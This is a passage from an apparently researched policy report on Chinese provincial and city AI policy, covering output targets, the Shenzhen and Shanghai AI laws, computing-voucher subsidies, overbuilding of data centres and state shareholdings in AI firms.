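Here *Xᵢ* is province *i*'s score for the combination and *Yᵢ* is its score for the outcome, such as a fast response. The result is 1 if no province scores higher for the combination than for the outcome.

The finding on speed is too weak to rely on. The analysis linked speed to one combination of conditions, strong AI companies and high political authority together with weak universities, with a consistency of 0.856. Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong fit it, but Anhui took 623 days to produce its plan, ranking 18th of the 24 provinces, and scored only 0.15 for speed. None of the five fastest provinces (Guizhou, Jiangxi, Zhejiang, Qinghai and Jilin) is among the four. The data also have small errors, since the article's text names Jiangxi as the first to respond and its table lists Guizhou.

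Provinces with more capacity generally took longer, which is a simpler and more believable pattern in the same data. Khanal and colleagues suggest that poorer provinces copied the central plan quickly to show loyalty, while richer ones spent time adapting it. Beijing, which has nearly 30 per cent of China's AI companies, was the slowest at 2,123 days, almost six years. Its AI industry was already well ahead of the others, and Cai Qi, its party secretary for most of that time, was close enough to Xi that he had little need to show his loyalty.

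The number of AI policies a province issued is a better guide to its effort than how quickly it responded. Both combinations of conditions associated with a large number of policies included high income per head. Shanghai issued 31, the most of any province, and Gansu issued one. Guangxi, a poor region on the border with Vietnam, is an exception. It was weak on all four conditions but issued 20 policies because its leaders hoped to make it a base for AI trade with Southeast Asia. In 2019 it held the first China-ASEAN summit on AI.

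Five other provinces that were weak on all four conditions also produced long-term plans. Almost any province will apparently produce a document if the central government requests one, and the same is likely true of requests about safety.

### Adding up the targets

Local enthusiasm is easiest to see in the targets for output. Thirteen provinces had figures for the core AI industry in 2020. In billions of yuan, Khanal and colleagues' table gives:

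Beijing 112 + Shanghai 100 + Guangdong 50 + Sichuan 50 + Zhejiang 34 + Chongqing 34 + Anhui 15 + Hubei 10 + Hunan 8 + Liaoning 6 + Jilin 5 + Heilongjiang 5 + Guangxi 3 = 432

That is almost three times the national target of 150 billion. The other totals are less lopsided:

| Target (billion yuan) | National plan | Sum of provincial targets | Provinces with a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core industry, 2020 | 150 | 432 | 13 |
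| Associated industries, 2020 | 1,000 | 1,958 | 14 |
| Core industry, 2025 | 400 | 704 | 8 |
| Associated industries, 2025 | 5,000 | 4,670 | 8 |

The total of 432 billion is partly based on estimates. Beijing never announced a target of 112 billion for 2020. Khanal and colleagues calculated it backwards from the plan the city published in 2023, and without it the total is 320 billion. They also estimated the figures for Zhejiang, Chongqing and Hubei from targets for other years, and Shanghai's target was for "important" AI industry, which may not be the same as core industry. Without these five, which include the two richest cities, the targets of the remaining eight provinces still add up to 142 billion, nearly the whole national target. An earlier count, in an essay published by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, came to 429 billion.

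The provincial sum in the last row is below the national target, but it includes only the eight provinces that gave figures for 2025. The other 23, including Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu, would have needed to add just 330 billion yuan between them to close the gap, so the shortfall does not show that provincial targets were modest.

High targets are easy to announce and can help a province attract firms, which probably explains much of the excess. Differences in definition may explain the rest. China's official classification of industries had no category for AI, and regions counted AI companies and their output in different ways. Shenzhen complained of this in 2022, in the official explanation of its AI law. The provincial targets therefore count different things, and are a better guide to ambition than to planned output.

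### Did local governments lead the way?

Fourteen Chinese provinces had issued 20 AI plans before the national plan appeared in July 2017. Ten provinces issued 11 plans in 2015, and seven issued nine in 2016. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that foreign commentators, who often describe China's AI strategy as a "top-down" national effort, have the order of events wrong. All 14 provinces issued more plans after July 2017, but many were old plans with small changes and a new label, which helped the provinces win central support for what they were already doing.

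In Zeng's account, the central government adopted local initiatives that seemed to work as national policy. It kept the policy vague so that provinces, ministries and companies could all fit their own projects into it. Zeng also gives private firms a large role, as Wu does in his work on techno-federalism. The arrangement suits central leaders because local governments bear the cost and the blame when an experiment fails.

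The timing of the early provincial plans does not settle whether the provinces influenced the centre or followed it. Some of these plans may have been responses to central policies. Internet Plus, a central plan of 2015, named AI as one of 11 emerging growth sectors, and in May 2016 four central bodies issued a three-year AI programme. One of Zeng's examples, a Guangdong plan of February 2016, was about intelligent manufacturing, which central policy already covered. But Zeng traces provincial AI plans back to 2009, so influence very likely ran in both directions.

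Zeng and Khanal et al. agree that provincial governments cared about economic growth and very little about geopolitics, but they differ over how far this departed from what the central government wanted. Khanal et al. emphasise the gap between central and local priorities. Zeng writes that economic growth was the most important goal of China's AI plans. If so, provinces that pursued growth were doing much of what the central government had asked. Neither study gives an example of a province weakening a safety rule.

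Local governments may also behave this way for reasons that have little to do with China's political system. Lin Zhu and three co-authors compared 200 official AI documents from the United States and China, issued between 2016 and July 2024. According to a summary by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), national policies differed considerably, but local ones were similar. A region's wealth and technological capacity mattered more than its country's political system. California and Guangdong tried to attract talent and capital and to bring universities and companies together, while Montana and Qinghai wrote modest, rather general policies.

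The US president does not appoint California's governor, yet the state tries to attract AI companies much as Guangdong does. This weakens the case that the promotion tournament is the main cause of local enthusiasm for AI. However, the study covers only four regions in each country, chosen from the most and least developed, and governments with similar policy documents can have very different powers over companies.

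### The plans for 2026 to 2030

In the latest round of five-year plans, Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all aim for global competitiveness in AI as a whole, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). The same three had the widest ambitions in the earlier plans. Other provinces are concentrating on what they already do well. Anhui is investing in chips, and Hubei in optical communications and displays. Henan, long a railway hub, now aims to become a centre for computing.

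The leading three also have different priorities. Beijing puts the most weight on research. Its plan calls for a set of industry-leading large models and for research spending above 6 per cent of the city's GDP, China Daily reported. Shanghai emphasises advanced manufacturing, including high-performance computing chips. It also aims for 4 trillion yuan of output from software and information services by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai outlines software and information services plan through 2030* (2026). Guangdong, home to Huawei and Tencent, intends to spread AI through every industry, according to PolicyCN's summary of its plans for 2026.

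Zhejiang, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, aims for 1.2 trillion yuan of core AI revenue in 2030. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Zhejiang sets 1.2t yuan AI industry target for 2030* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 713.1 billion, up 20 per cent in a year. The province can therefore meet its target with growth of about 11 per cent a year, roughly half the 2025 rate. Cities within the province set targets too. Shaoxing, better known for textiles and rice wine, plans on more than 70 billion yuan of core AI revenue by 2030, according to China Daily's *Shaoxing unveils AI development plan for 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026). That is almost half of the State Council's 2020 goal for the whole country.

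Defining the AI industry remains a problem. INP-WealthPK (2026), a Pakistani news service, reported that MIIT's minister put China's entire core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. But Zhejiang's 713 billion, Shanghai's 637 billion and Guangdong's 300 billion alone add up to 1.65 trillion. According to a Guangdong official cited in *Guangdong's AI industry exceeds 300 billion yuan, grows over 40 percent* (Li and Zheng, 2026), the province had about a quarter of the national total, which fits the minister's figure. Zhejiang and Shanghai probably count more kinds of business as AI. If superiors reward officials for the size of their AI industry, they are relying on a figure even easier to adjust than cities' old air-quality reports, because local governments can also choose what to measure.

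### What the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws relax

Plans set goals but do not change what a company may legally do. Two cities went further in 2022, when China had no national AI law. Shenzhen passed its own on 30 August and Shanghai on 22 September. Both laws mainly support the industry, through measures such as money, land, public data, computing power and government purchasing. Only 10 of the 73 articles in Shenzhen's law and 7 of the 72 in Shanghai's are in the chapters on governance.

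Article 44, on early trials, is the clearest relaxation in the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2022). A company may test a low-risk AI product that meets advanced international standards if no national or local standard exists for it, but the article does not permit companies to break existing standards. It also excludes areas that involve national security, the public interest or people's personal safety.

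Under Article 65 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022), city departments "may" draw up a list of minor offences in AI development that they will not penalise. Officials would instead criticise the offender, offer guidance or call a meeting. Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer quoted in China Services Info's *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI*, defended the idea, arguing that research always involves mistakes.

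Both laws also divide AI products by risk. Shenzhen requires an assessment and a risk warning in advance for high-risk applications. For other applications, the company only has to disclose them beforehand, and the authorities track them afterwards. Shanghai lists high-risk products and reviews them for compliance, and it treats the rest more lightly. Neither law defines high risk. Each leaves the details to later measures by the city government, which has invested in the industry and would decide how much of it needs checking in advance.

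These provisions bear on local power over enforcement, the third of the four conditions for the weakening claim, because they give city officials legal grounds for leniency toward a firm. But the central government had approved of such experiments, and a city that is lenient within limits that central officials have accepted is not undermining them. In 2020 the central party and State Council offices told Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring new fields, including AI, and Shenzhen cited this instruction when it explained its law. According to Fudan University, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology have supported AI pilot zones in Shanghai.

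### New duties, and who supervises them

The Shenzhen and Shanghai laws also prohibit AI products that endanger national security or people's safety, violate privacy, discriminate against users or use algorithms to cheat consumers. Shenzhen requires organisations to assess the possible harms of their AI products and to train their AI staff in ethics. Providers must also explain, in terms the public can understand, any algorithm used in public decisions or in business that affects the public interest. Shanghai forbids employers from setting discriminatory conditions when they use AI in hiring or promotion, and it assigns supervision of biometric identification to the city's cyberspace office and other departments.

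Much of this is only weakly binding. Shanghai only "encourages" developers of algorithms that affect the public interest to submit evaluation reports. Shenzhen's law sets no fines of its own for prohibited conduct and refers to national laws on security, personal data and consumer rights. Neither city's law includes a specific test for dangerous capabilities in advanced models, which is unsurprising because both passed before the release of ChatGPT.

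Each city also provided for an ethics committee. Shanghai's consists of experts who write guidelines, assess potential risks and advise the government. Shenzhen's has the stronger mandate on paper, since it is supposed to monitor whether companies follow ethical and security norms. But its daily work falls to the municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, which is also responsible for developing the AI industry. People are to report violations to the same bureau or to an industry association. By contrast, the central government separated coal mine inspectors from the officials responsible for production in 2003.

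### Have the cities used these powers?

No public record appears to show Shenzhen approving a trial under Article 44 or Shanghai excusing an AI company under Article 65. The closest thing is a list of offences exempt from penalty, issued in March 2023 by Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization, the city's lead department for AI, and valid until May 2028. Of its seven entries, three concern radio equipment, three concern controlled chemicals, one concerns using more electricity than a contract allows, and none concerns AI. A closing note lets officials excuse other minor offences that qualify under national law, so they could still excuse an AI company on that basis.

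Such lists also predate Shanghai's AI law, which extended them to a new industry. The city issued one in 2019 that covered 34 minor offences, including misstatements in advertising and faulty firefighting equipment, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Companies given pass on minor breaches* (2019). According to Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *上海市再推出 4 份企业轻微违法免罚清单* (2021) (roughly, "Shanghai Issues Four More Lists of Minor Business Offences Exempt from Penalty"), the city issued the lists because the national Administrative Penalty Law already allowed officials to excuse minor offences, but its wording was so general that inspectors were afraid to do it.

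The promotional parts of the laws have had more visible effects. The Qianhai Management Bureau's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone* cites Shenzhen's AI law as one of the grounds for subsidies in Qianhai, a development zone in the city. The central government has since acted on AI ethics, which the laws also cover. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies issued national rules for the ethical review of AI research, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

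The lack of recorded cases suggests, but doesn't prove, that the leniency clauses have had little effect. An inspector who talks to a company instead of penalizing it may publish nothing, whereas a subsidy has to appear in a budget or an announcement.

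## Computing vouchers and the data-centre building race

The best-documented local support for AI is the computing voucher, through which a city pays part of a firm's bill for renting computing power. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and serving it to customers takes more. Small firms can rarely buy that many chips, so they rent them from data centres. Local governments also subsidise building data centres, so they increase both the demand for computing power and the supply.

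### From application to payout in Shanghai

In July 2025 Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization announced 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) of vouchers in *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025) (roughly, "Measures to Further Expand the Use of AI in Shanghai"). Of this, 600 million is for computing vouchers, 300 million for model vouchers and 100 million for data vouchers. Model vouchers repay up to half of what a firm spends on another company's AI model, and data vouchers repay up to 30 per cent of the price of training data. The limit for each model or data voucher is 5 million yuan.

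Shanghai pays its computing vouchers as refunds. The commission's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) (roughly, "Notice on Applying for Shanghai's AI Subsidies in 2026") sets out the procedure. A firm rents chips from a provider with which it has no ownership ties and pays the bill. It then applies in one of four rounds a year. The first round in 2026 ran from 8 to 27 May. The application includes contracts, bank receipts and an accountant's audit of the spending. District officials check that the papers are genuine and complete, and send their opinion to the city within a week of the deadline. If a later inspection finds a breach, the firm must return the money. Providers can also apply on their customers' behalf through a city platform.

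The firm must also list each training job, with the size of the model, the amount of data, the type and number of chips, and the start and end times to the second. Reviewers can pick any line and ask to see the original computer log. In the city's sample form, a firm rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and uses 10,190 of those chip-days, or 88 per cent.

A firm that rents 10 million yuan of computing a year gets back at most 3 million at the ordinary city rate of up to 30 per cent. The audit counts spending before value-added tax, so if the bill includes tax at 6 per cent, the eligible amount is 9.43 million and the refund is at most 2.83 million.

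Young and small firms can get much more support, because the city and the district together may cover up to 100 per cent of their rent for at most one year. If the same firm qualified, it could pay nothing in its first year and 7 million yuan in its second, ignoring tax. Public money would then cover 13 million of its 20 million yuan bill, or 65 per cent.

Very few firms can get this. The budget of 600 million yuan would cover the ordinary rate for 200 firms of this size, but the full rent for only 60. Officials therefore have to choose, and they have partly delegated the choice. At one city-backed incubator for large-model companies, the operator writes a letter for each tenant certifying that the firm is developing well and recommending a subsidy rate.

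### What other cities would pay

The official rules of four cities show that the same firm would receive very different amounts elsewhere. The table assumes that all of the firm's rent falls within the eligible period.

| City and year of rules | Rate | Limit per firm (yuan) | Maximum for a firm renting 10 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2025 | 30%; up to 100% for one year if early-stage, with district money | None stated | 3 million; 10 million |
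| Shenzhen, 2025 | 50%; 60% if under a year old | 10 million a year | 5 million; 6 million |
| Hangzhou, 2024 | 30% on Chinese chips; generally 20% on others | 8 million a year | 3 million; 2 million |
| Beijing, 2025 | 20% | 30 million | Nothing |
| Beijing, 2026 | 20% for open-source projects; 10% for newly approved models | 1 million; 300,000 | 1 million; 300,000 |

Shenzhen calls its version a "training voucher", which a firm gives to a data centre as part payment. The Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025; roughly, "Guide to Applying for Shenzhen Training Vouchers, Second Round of 2025") lets a firm apply with a signed contract before it has paid for everything. The bureau commissions a check, publishes a list of proposed recipients for comment, and issues vouchers within 60 working days. The data centre exchanges the voucher for cash after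 completing the work, under a separate guide, *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026). This helps start-ups that are short of money, whereas in Shanghai a firm that applies for itself has to pay the full 10 million first.

Beijing has used its vouchers mainly to help large users. An earlier set of Beijing rules paid 20 per cent of a user's computing bill, up to 2 million yuan a year. The 2025 rules kept the rate but raised the limit to 30 million, so a firm had to spend 150 million to receive the maximum. They also required projects that trained large models, or ran platforms serving them, to use at least 80 million yuan of computing. The minimum was 20 million for developers of general-purpose agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

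The 2026 rules reversed much of this. Companies working on projects that the city or MIIT has prioritised can still claim 20 per cent, but only up to 5 million yuan. Smaller users can now claim too, under the two categories in the table. The most generous terms, 50 per cent up to 30 million yuan, now go to a favoured class of research institutes. The 2026 round covers less than seven months of computing, so the cut for large companies is smaller than the limits alone suggest.

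Districts add their own money. Beijing's E-Town, a development zone in the city's south-east, has a budget of 100 million yuan a year and pays 30 per cent of a firm's bill up to 20 million, according to its voucher guide for the first half of 2026, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). The firm with a bill of 10 million, which got nothing from Beijing in 2025, could get 3 million from E-Town. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, also offers 30 per cent, up to 6 million. Beijing limits the total from all levels of government to half the approved cost of any contract. Shenzhen's reviewers reject a project that has already received more than half of its contract value from other public funds, according to their checklist, *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* (2026). Read literally, this rule would let a firm in Longgang claim 30 per cent from the district and another 50 per cent from the city.

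### Better rates for Chinese chips

Hangzhou gives larger subsidies to firms that use Chinese hardware. They can recover up to 30 per cent of their costs, while most others can recover up to 20 per cent. Firms that build services on certain officially filed models also qualify for the 30 per cent rate, whatever chips they use. The gap is wider in Wenzhou, another city in Zhejiang. Wenzhou Municipal Government Office's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025) (roughly, "Policies to Accelerate AI Innovation in Wenzhou, 2025–2027") sets rates of 30 per cent for Chinese hardware and 10 per cent for other hardware. But the city pays each user no more than 500,000 yuan a year, so the difference is worth little to a large firm.

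Other cities support Chinese chips on the supply side. Shanghai pays up to 10 per cent of the cost of building facilities that use them. E-Town refunds up to 10 per cent of what cloud companies spend on servers with Chinese AI chips, according to its guide to the reward, *经开区2025年国产算力底座专项奖励办事指南* (2025). Shanghai also aims for 200 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2027 (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ calculations a second), with more than 70 per cent of it on technology under Chinese control, according to the city's plan for cloud computing, *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025). Neither Shenzhen's 2025 guide nor Beijing's voucher rules for 2025 and 2026 include a special rate for Chinese chips.

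The city of Beijing's 2026 rules exclude any hardware that central agencies have declared a security risk or advised against using. A central agency can therefore end the city's subsidy for a foreign chip by issuing a warning about it. Shanghai's forms are less strict. The sample audit lists Nvidia's A100 and H100, whose sale to China the United States has restricted, next to Huawei's Ascend 910B.

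These preferences cost cities money and serve the central government's goal of self-sufficiency in chips. In Bartley's account of the chip industry, local governments spent on whatever promised local returns. Here they are paying firms to use hardware that many would not otherwise choose, which looks more like obedience, although a city with its own chip companies also gains.

### How large is Hangzhou's scheme?

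Published figures for Hangzhou's vouchers differ by a factor of ten. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026), an American Affairs essay on Chinese AI policy, and China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) both give 10 billion yuan over four years. But *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025), on the city's own news portal, gives 1 billion yuan over four years.

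The smaller figure, 1 billion yuan, is correct. The city government's measures of July 2024 set the budget at 250 million yuan a year until the end of 2027, which comes to 1 billion yuan over the four budget years from 2024 to 2027. The error probably arose in translation. Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, so 1 billion yuan is written as "10" followed by the character for that unit, which a translator can easily turn into 10 billion.

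Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for training vouchers, 100 million for model vouchers and 50 million for data vouchers, as Fu (2024) reported in *500 million yuan training coupons, 100 million yuan model coupons*. Hangzhou is spending half as much on computing as Shenzhen, whereas 10 billion yuan over four years would have been five times as much.

Both Hangzhou reports from June 2025 also mention combined subsidies of up to 60 per cent. Under the 2024 measures the city pays at most 30 per cent, so other levels of government presumably pay the rest.

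### How the schemes spread, and whether cities outbid one another

The central government encouraged vouchers before most cities had them. The NDRC included them in its December 2023 guidance for a national computing network, according to *From Vouchers to Visas*, by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. Cities and provinces then wrote their own. Wenzhou's policy cites Zhejiang province's, and the voucher rules of Jiangxi, an inland province, cite its plan for joining the national network. Quanzhou, a manufacturing city in Fujian, has offered 30 per cent since October 2024, up to 300,000 yuan a firm, and splits the cost equally with its counties. Heilongjiang, in the far north-east, issued its first vouchers only in the summer of 2026, China Electronics News reported.

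Vouchers therefore spread through the ordinary chain of command, with each level citing the one above. Some local governments also help firms get vouchers from higher levels of government. Shanghai promises to recommend its firms for national vouchers. Under a draft policy, Beijing's sub-centre, the district to which the city government has moved, would help firms get both city and national ones.

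American Affairs argues that provinces compete to offer more generous subsidies, and the documents offer some support for this. Shenzhen raised its limit per firm from 3 million yuan in its 2024 guide, *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024), to 10 million in 2025, and Beijing raised its limit from 2 million to 30 million. In a draft plan of April 2025, Hangzhou aimed to have the lowest computing costs in the country, which would require it to undercut other cities. E-Town competes on speed. In July 2026 it opened a platform that deducts model vouchers at purchase, with subsidies of up to 65 per cent, according to iEtown's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). It plans to speed up its computing vouchers as well.

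But a bidding war should also raise the rates, which have hardly moved. Beijing paid companies 20 per cent under all three sets of rules, and Shenzhen has stayed at 50 per cent. Beijing then cut its limit for companies in 2026. There is also little sign that vouchers decide where firms settle. The sums are small even by local standards. Shenzhen's three kinds of voucher total 650 million yuan a year, while the city and its districts planned to raise 4.5 billion yuan for AI policies in 2025, according to 环球网 (Huanqiu)'s report *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策* (2025) on a city press conference. Cities do compete for firms, partly by offering vouchers, but the evidence that this competition keeps pushing voucher subsidies up is weak.

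### Parks, counties and the western plan

Local governments have been at least as keen to build computing capacity as to subsidise its use through vouchers. Some of this building is in AI parks. Shanghai has "AI towns" in Pudong and Xuhui districts, where a qualifying firm can receive 1 million yuan each of computing, model and data vouchers, covering up to 100 per cent of its costs, and start-up teams may pay reduced rent or none for six months to three years. Hangzhou plans its own AI parks and encourages its districts to waive rent. It also pays part of the interest on loans for new computing facilities that cost at least 50 million yuan and fit the city's plan, up to 10 million yuan a year for each company.

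Much smaller places are also building data centres. Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Backlash vs boom* that Jiashan, a Zhejiang county bordering Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre. This phase provides 15 EFLOPS, half the planned total. In July 2026 the authorities announced a plan to invest 100 billion yuan in a computing park on an island in Shatian, a coastal town in the Guangdong city of Dongguan. Chen noted that Chinese local officials compete for data centres, while American residents often fight having them near their homes.

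Since 2022, the NDRC's "eastern data, western computing" programme has set out where the central government wants data centres built. It designates eight national hubs and ten data-centre clusters, and directs computing work from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheap electricity and cool weather. A company in Shanghai can train a model in Inner Mongolia, for example. Tasks that need an instant response are harder to move, so some of the clusters are in the east. Jiashan lies within one of these, while Dongguan is outside Guangdong's cluster, which is further north in Shaoguan.

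Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the south-west, shows what the plan can do. It has hydroelectric power, a mild climate and almost no AI developers. An essay in American Affairs projects that its computing capacity will reach 190 EFLOPS in 2026, spread over more than fifty data centres that serve companies such as Huawei and Tencent. The local power bureau built five substations and 130 transmission lines to supply one development zone. The essay argues that provinces like Guizhou found this role because of their natural resources, not because Beijing assigned it to them. That is partly right, but the NDRC also chose Guizhou as a hub, which brought demand that the province could not have created alone.

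The plan has also given other places a model to imitate. Lichuan, a small mountain city in Hubei, which is not one of the eight hubs, has a computing centre with 0.15 EFLOPS, a hundredth of the capacity of Jiashan's first phase. Xinhua reports that the centre's use is above 80 per cent, and some of its spare capacity goes to an AI model for local tourism. In June 2025 Yuzhong, a central district of Chongqing, adopted a subsidy for firms that "absorb", or use, computing capacity. It also pays companies that build more capacity, and hopes to profit from an arrangement that brings computing from Xinjiang to the city.

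### Idle machines and Xi's question

Much of this capacity appeared to be idle in 2025. In March, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused. In July, Reuters reported that data centres were running at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. Many investors had built data centres to train large models, but demand then shifted toward running trained models, which favours different hardware and sites closer to customers.

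Xi Jinping raised the problem the same month. He said that projects everywhere centred on AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, in the translation American Affairs quotes, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" The People's Daily, the party's newspaper, presented this as advice to local officials to invest prudently and not run up debt for quick results.

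Central agencies had already begun to act. According to Reuters, the NDRC surveyed the sector in early 2025. It then required new projects to have an electricity contract and meet a minimum utilisation rate, and barred local governments from taking part in small data-centre projects. MIIT was working with the state telecommunications companies on a network to sell one region's surplus computing power to customers in another. In late August an NDRC official promised to prevent disorderly competition and a follow-the-crowd approach in AI.

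Other central messages encouraged local governments to do more. The State Council's AI Plus plan, issued the same month, calls for AI to be used across 70 per cent of six key areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Central investment funds for AI also usually require provinces to contribute money. An official who heard Xi's question in July and read the plan in August would have had little reason to cut spending, though he might reasonably have decided to spend with more care.

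Few local governments seem to have spent less after Xi's question. Shanghai issued its 1 billion yuan of vouchers on 28 July, eleven days after the People's Daily article. Xi presumably did not have Shanghai in mind, since it is a leading AI city, but Wenzhou followed at the end of August and Heilongjiang a year later. The Shatian plan, which was enormous for a town government, came twelve months after Xi's question.

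### Did the controls work?

At the end of June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, according to MIIT figures reported by Xinhua. That was 177 per cent more than a year earlier, which implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025. If the controls were meant to slow construction, they failed. They may still have prevented unneeded construction, since 71.4 per cent of computing capacity nationwide was in use, according to MIIT.

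MIIT's rate of use is hard to compare with the figures for 2025. The middle of the Reuters range, a quarter, would put about 200 of the 790 EFLOPS in use in mid-2025. Applying MIIT's rate to the total for June 2026 gives 1,560 EFLOPS, which would be an almost eightfold rise in a year. Demand for AI grew very quickly, but the two rates probably measure different things. MIIT's covers all kinds of computing facilities, while the press reports concentrated on new AI centres.

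Subsidies make the rate of use even harder to interpret. A chip may count as used whenever a customer rents it, or only when it is doing calculations, and the customer in Shanghai's sample form left 12 per cent of its rented time unused. Vouchers make it cheaper to rent capacity for work of little value, so a higher rate in a district that offers them partly reflects the subsidy. Local governments that must show a minimum rate before they can build data centres have a reason to keep subsidising use.

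If it applies to AI computing, the 71.4 per cent figure, even taken at face value, leaves some 625 EFLOPS unused, more than three times Guizhou's expected capacity. Some of this is ordinary slack, since no data centre runs at full capacity all the time. In July 2026, Chen found experts still worried about overbuilding. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, wrote in its 2025 report on the computing economy that unmet demand was growing and national planning was incomplete. Overbuilding and unmet demand can coexist. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that Chinese developers lack the most advanced chips, and county data centres with weaker chips do not fill that gap.

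### Control of spending and control of safety

This case mainly shows that the central government can steer local spending but has not stopped it. It has had some influence over where data centres go and which chips they contain, but much less over how many places build them.

The central government could see that local governments were building too many data centres, but it could not correct the excess quickly. Local governments did not hide the data centres, and the NDRC could count them, since each needs land, a large electricity connection and usually an opening ceremony. The correction was slow partly because central leaders wanted a great deal of computing and objected only to waste. The cost also falls more locally than the harm from severe risks would, because a county that builds a data centre nobody uses is left with much of the debt.

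Local governments spend their own money on data centres, within a central policy that favours AI, and the offices that hand out vouchers generally do not approve models for release. Overbuilding therefore does not show that local governments also ignore safety rules.

Cheap computing could still affect safety by widening the group of people who can develop AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute judges that vouchers suit small, specialised models and are far too small to pay for training a leading one. Most of the voucher limits support this judgement, since 8 or 10 million yuan is only a little over $1 million. It fits Beijing's 2025 scheme less well, because that scheme excluded small users and paid up to 30 million yuan. Even a few million yuan is ample for altering an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, and such alterations can remove its developer's safeguards.

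The voucher rules contain few safeguards against this. Shanghai's applicants for model and data vouchers sign a pledge not to endanger national security or public safety, but applicants for computing vouchers promise only that their papers are truthful, that they have not claimed other city money for the same costs, that they will use the computing for their own AI work, and that they will not interfere in the review. Shenzhen asks for ethics approvals where national law requires them. Several schemes pay only for models that have passed the CAC's filing procedure, or require proof of filing. None of the four cities makes its computing vouchers conditional on a test for dangerous capabilities.

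The paperwork could nevertheless be useful to a safety regulator. Shanghai's job lists record who trained each model, its size, the amount of data, the chips used and when the training took place. Governments worried about severe risks have looked for ways to get this information about the largest training runs. Shanghai collects it to prevent fraud, and the notice does not provide for sharing it with the CAC or anyone else responsible for safety. The lists would also omit many of the most capable models, because firms such as Alibaba, which trains models on its own cloud, cannot claim vouchers for computing they own or rent from an affiliate.

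Competition between cities may reduce even this information. E-Town's new platform checks a firm's credit record automatically and pays at once, which is convenient for the firm but leaves officials with no application to read. Beijing has started a similar trial for open-source projects. Cloud platforms supply the records and developers do not have to apply, but a city agency still reviews each project before paying.

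Local money can also pay for safety work. Shanghai's measures of July 2025 offer up to 20 million yuan, covering at most half of the total cost, for platforms that provide services such as testing and the safe governance of advanced AI. That is four times the limit for a model voucher. There is no public record of whether anyone has received this funding.

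## State shareholdings in AI developers

A city that gives a firm computing vouchers gains from the firm's success only through taxes and jobs, while one that buys shares also profits when the firm's value rises and loses money when it falls. If local support gives governments a reason to protect developers from regulators, that reason should be strongest for governments that are shareholders.

### The official champions and the newer developers

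In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to lead work in particular fields of AI. It added a fifth in 2018 and ten more in 2019. Scholars usually call these 15 firms China's AI national champions. Two legal scholars, Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, looked up how much of each firm the state owned in December 2024:

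| Named | Firm | Assigned field | State equity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Alibaba Cloud | Smart cities | 0 |
| 2017 | Baidu | Autonomous vehicles | 0 |
| 2017 | Tencent | Medical imaging | 0 |
| 2017 | iFlytek | Voice | 13.25 |
| 2018 | SenseTime | Intelligent vision | 0 |
| 2019 | Yitu | Visual computing | 23.72 |
| 2019 | Mininglamp | Marketing | 0 |
| 2019 | Huawei | Basic software and hardware | 0 |
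| 2019 | Ping An | Financial inclusion | 13.43 |
| 2019 | Hikvision | Video perception | 41.6 |
| 2019 | JD.com | Supply chains | 0 |
| 2019 | Megvii | Visual perception | 0 |
| 2019 | Qihoo 360 | Security | 0.56 |
| 2019 | TAL Education | Education | 0 |
| 2019 | Xiaomi | Home automation | 0 |

The average state shareholding is 6.17 per cent, but Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, accounts for almost half of it. Without Hikvision, the average falls to 3.6 per cent. Cheng and Lim write that the state owns equity in only three of the firms, although their table shows five.

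Little of this equity clearly belongs to local governments. Hikvision's main shareholder is a central state-owned electronics group, and iFlytek's large state investor is China Mobile, a telecommunications company also owned by the central government. The clearest local stake is in Ping An, an insurer, where an investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen holds 5.29 per cent.

The table's figures cover only the listed parent company or the main operating company, so a zero doesn't rule out state shares in subsidiaries. A fund controlled by the CAC, for example, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. These "golden shares" are often about 1 per cent, but can carry a board seat and a veto over important decisions, such as appointing executives.

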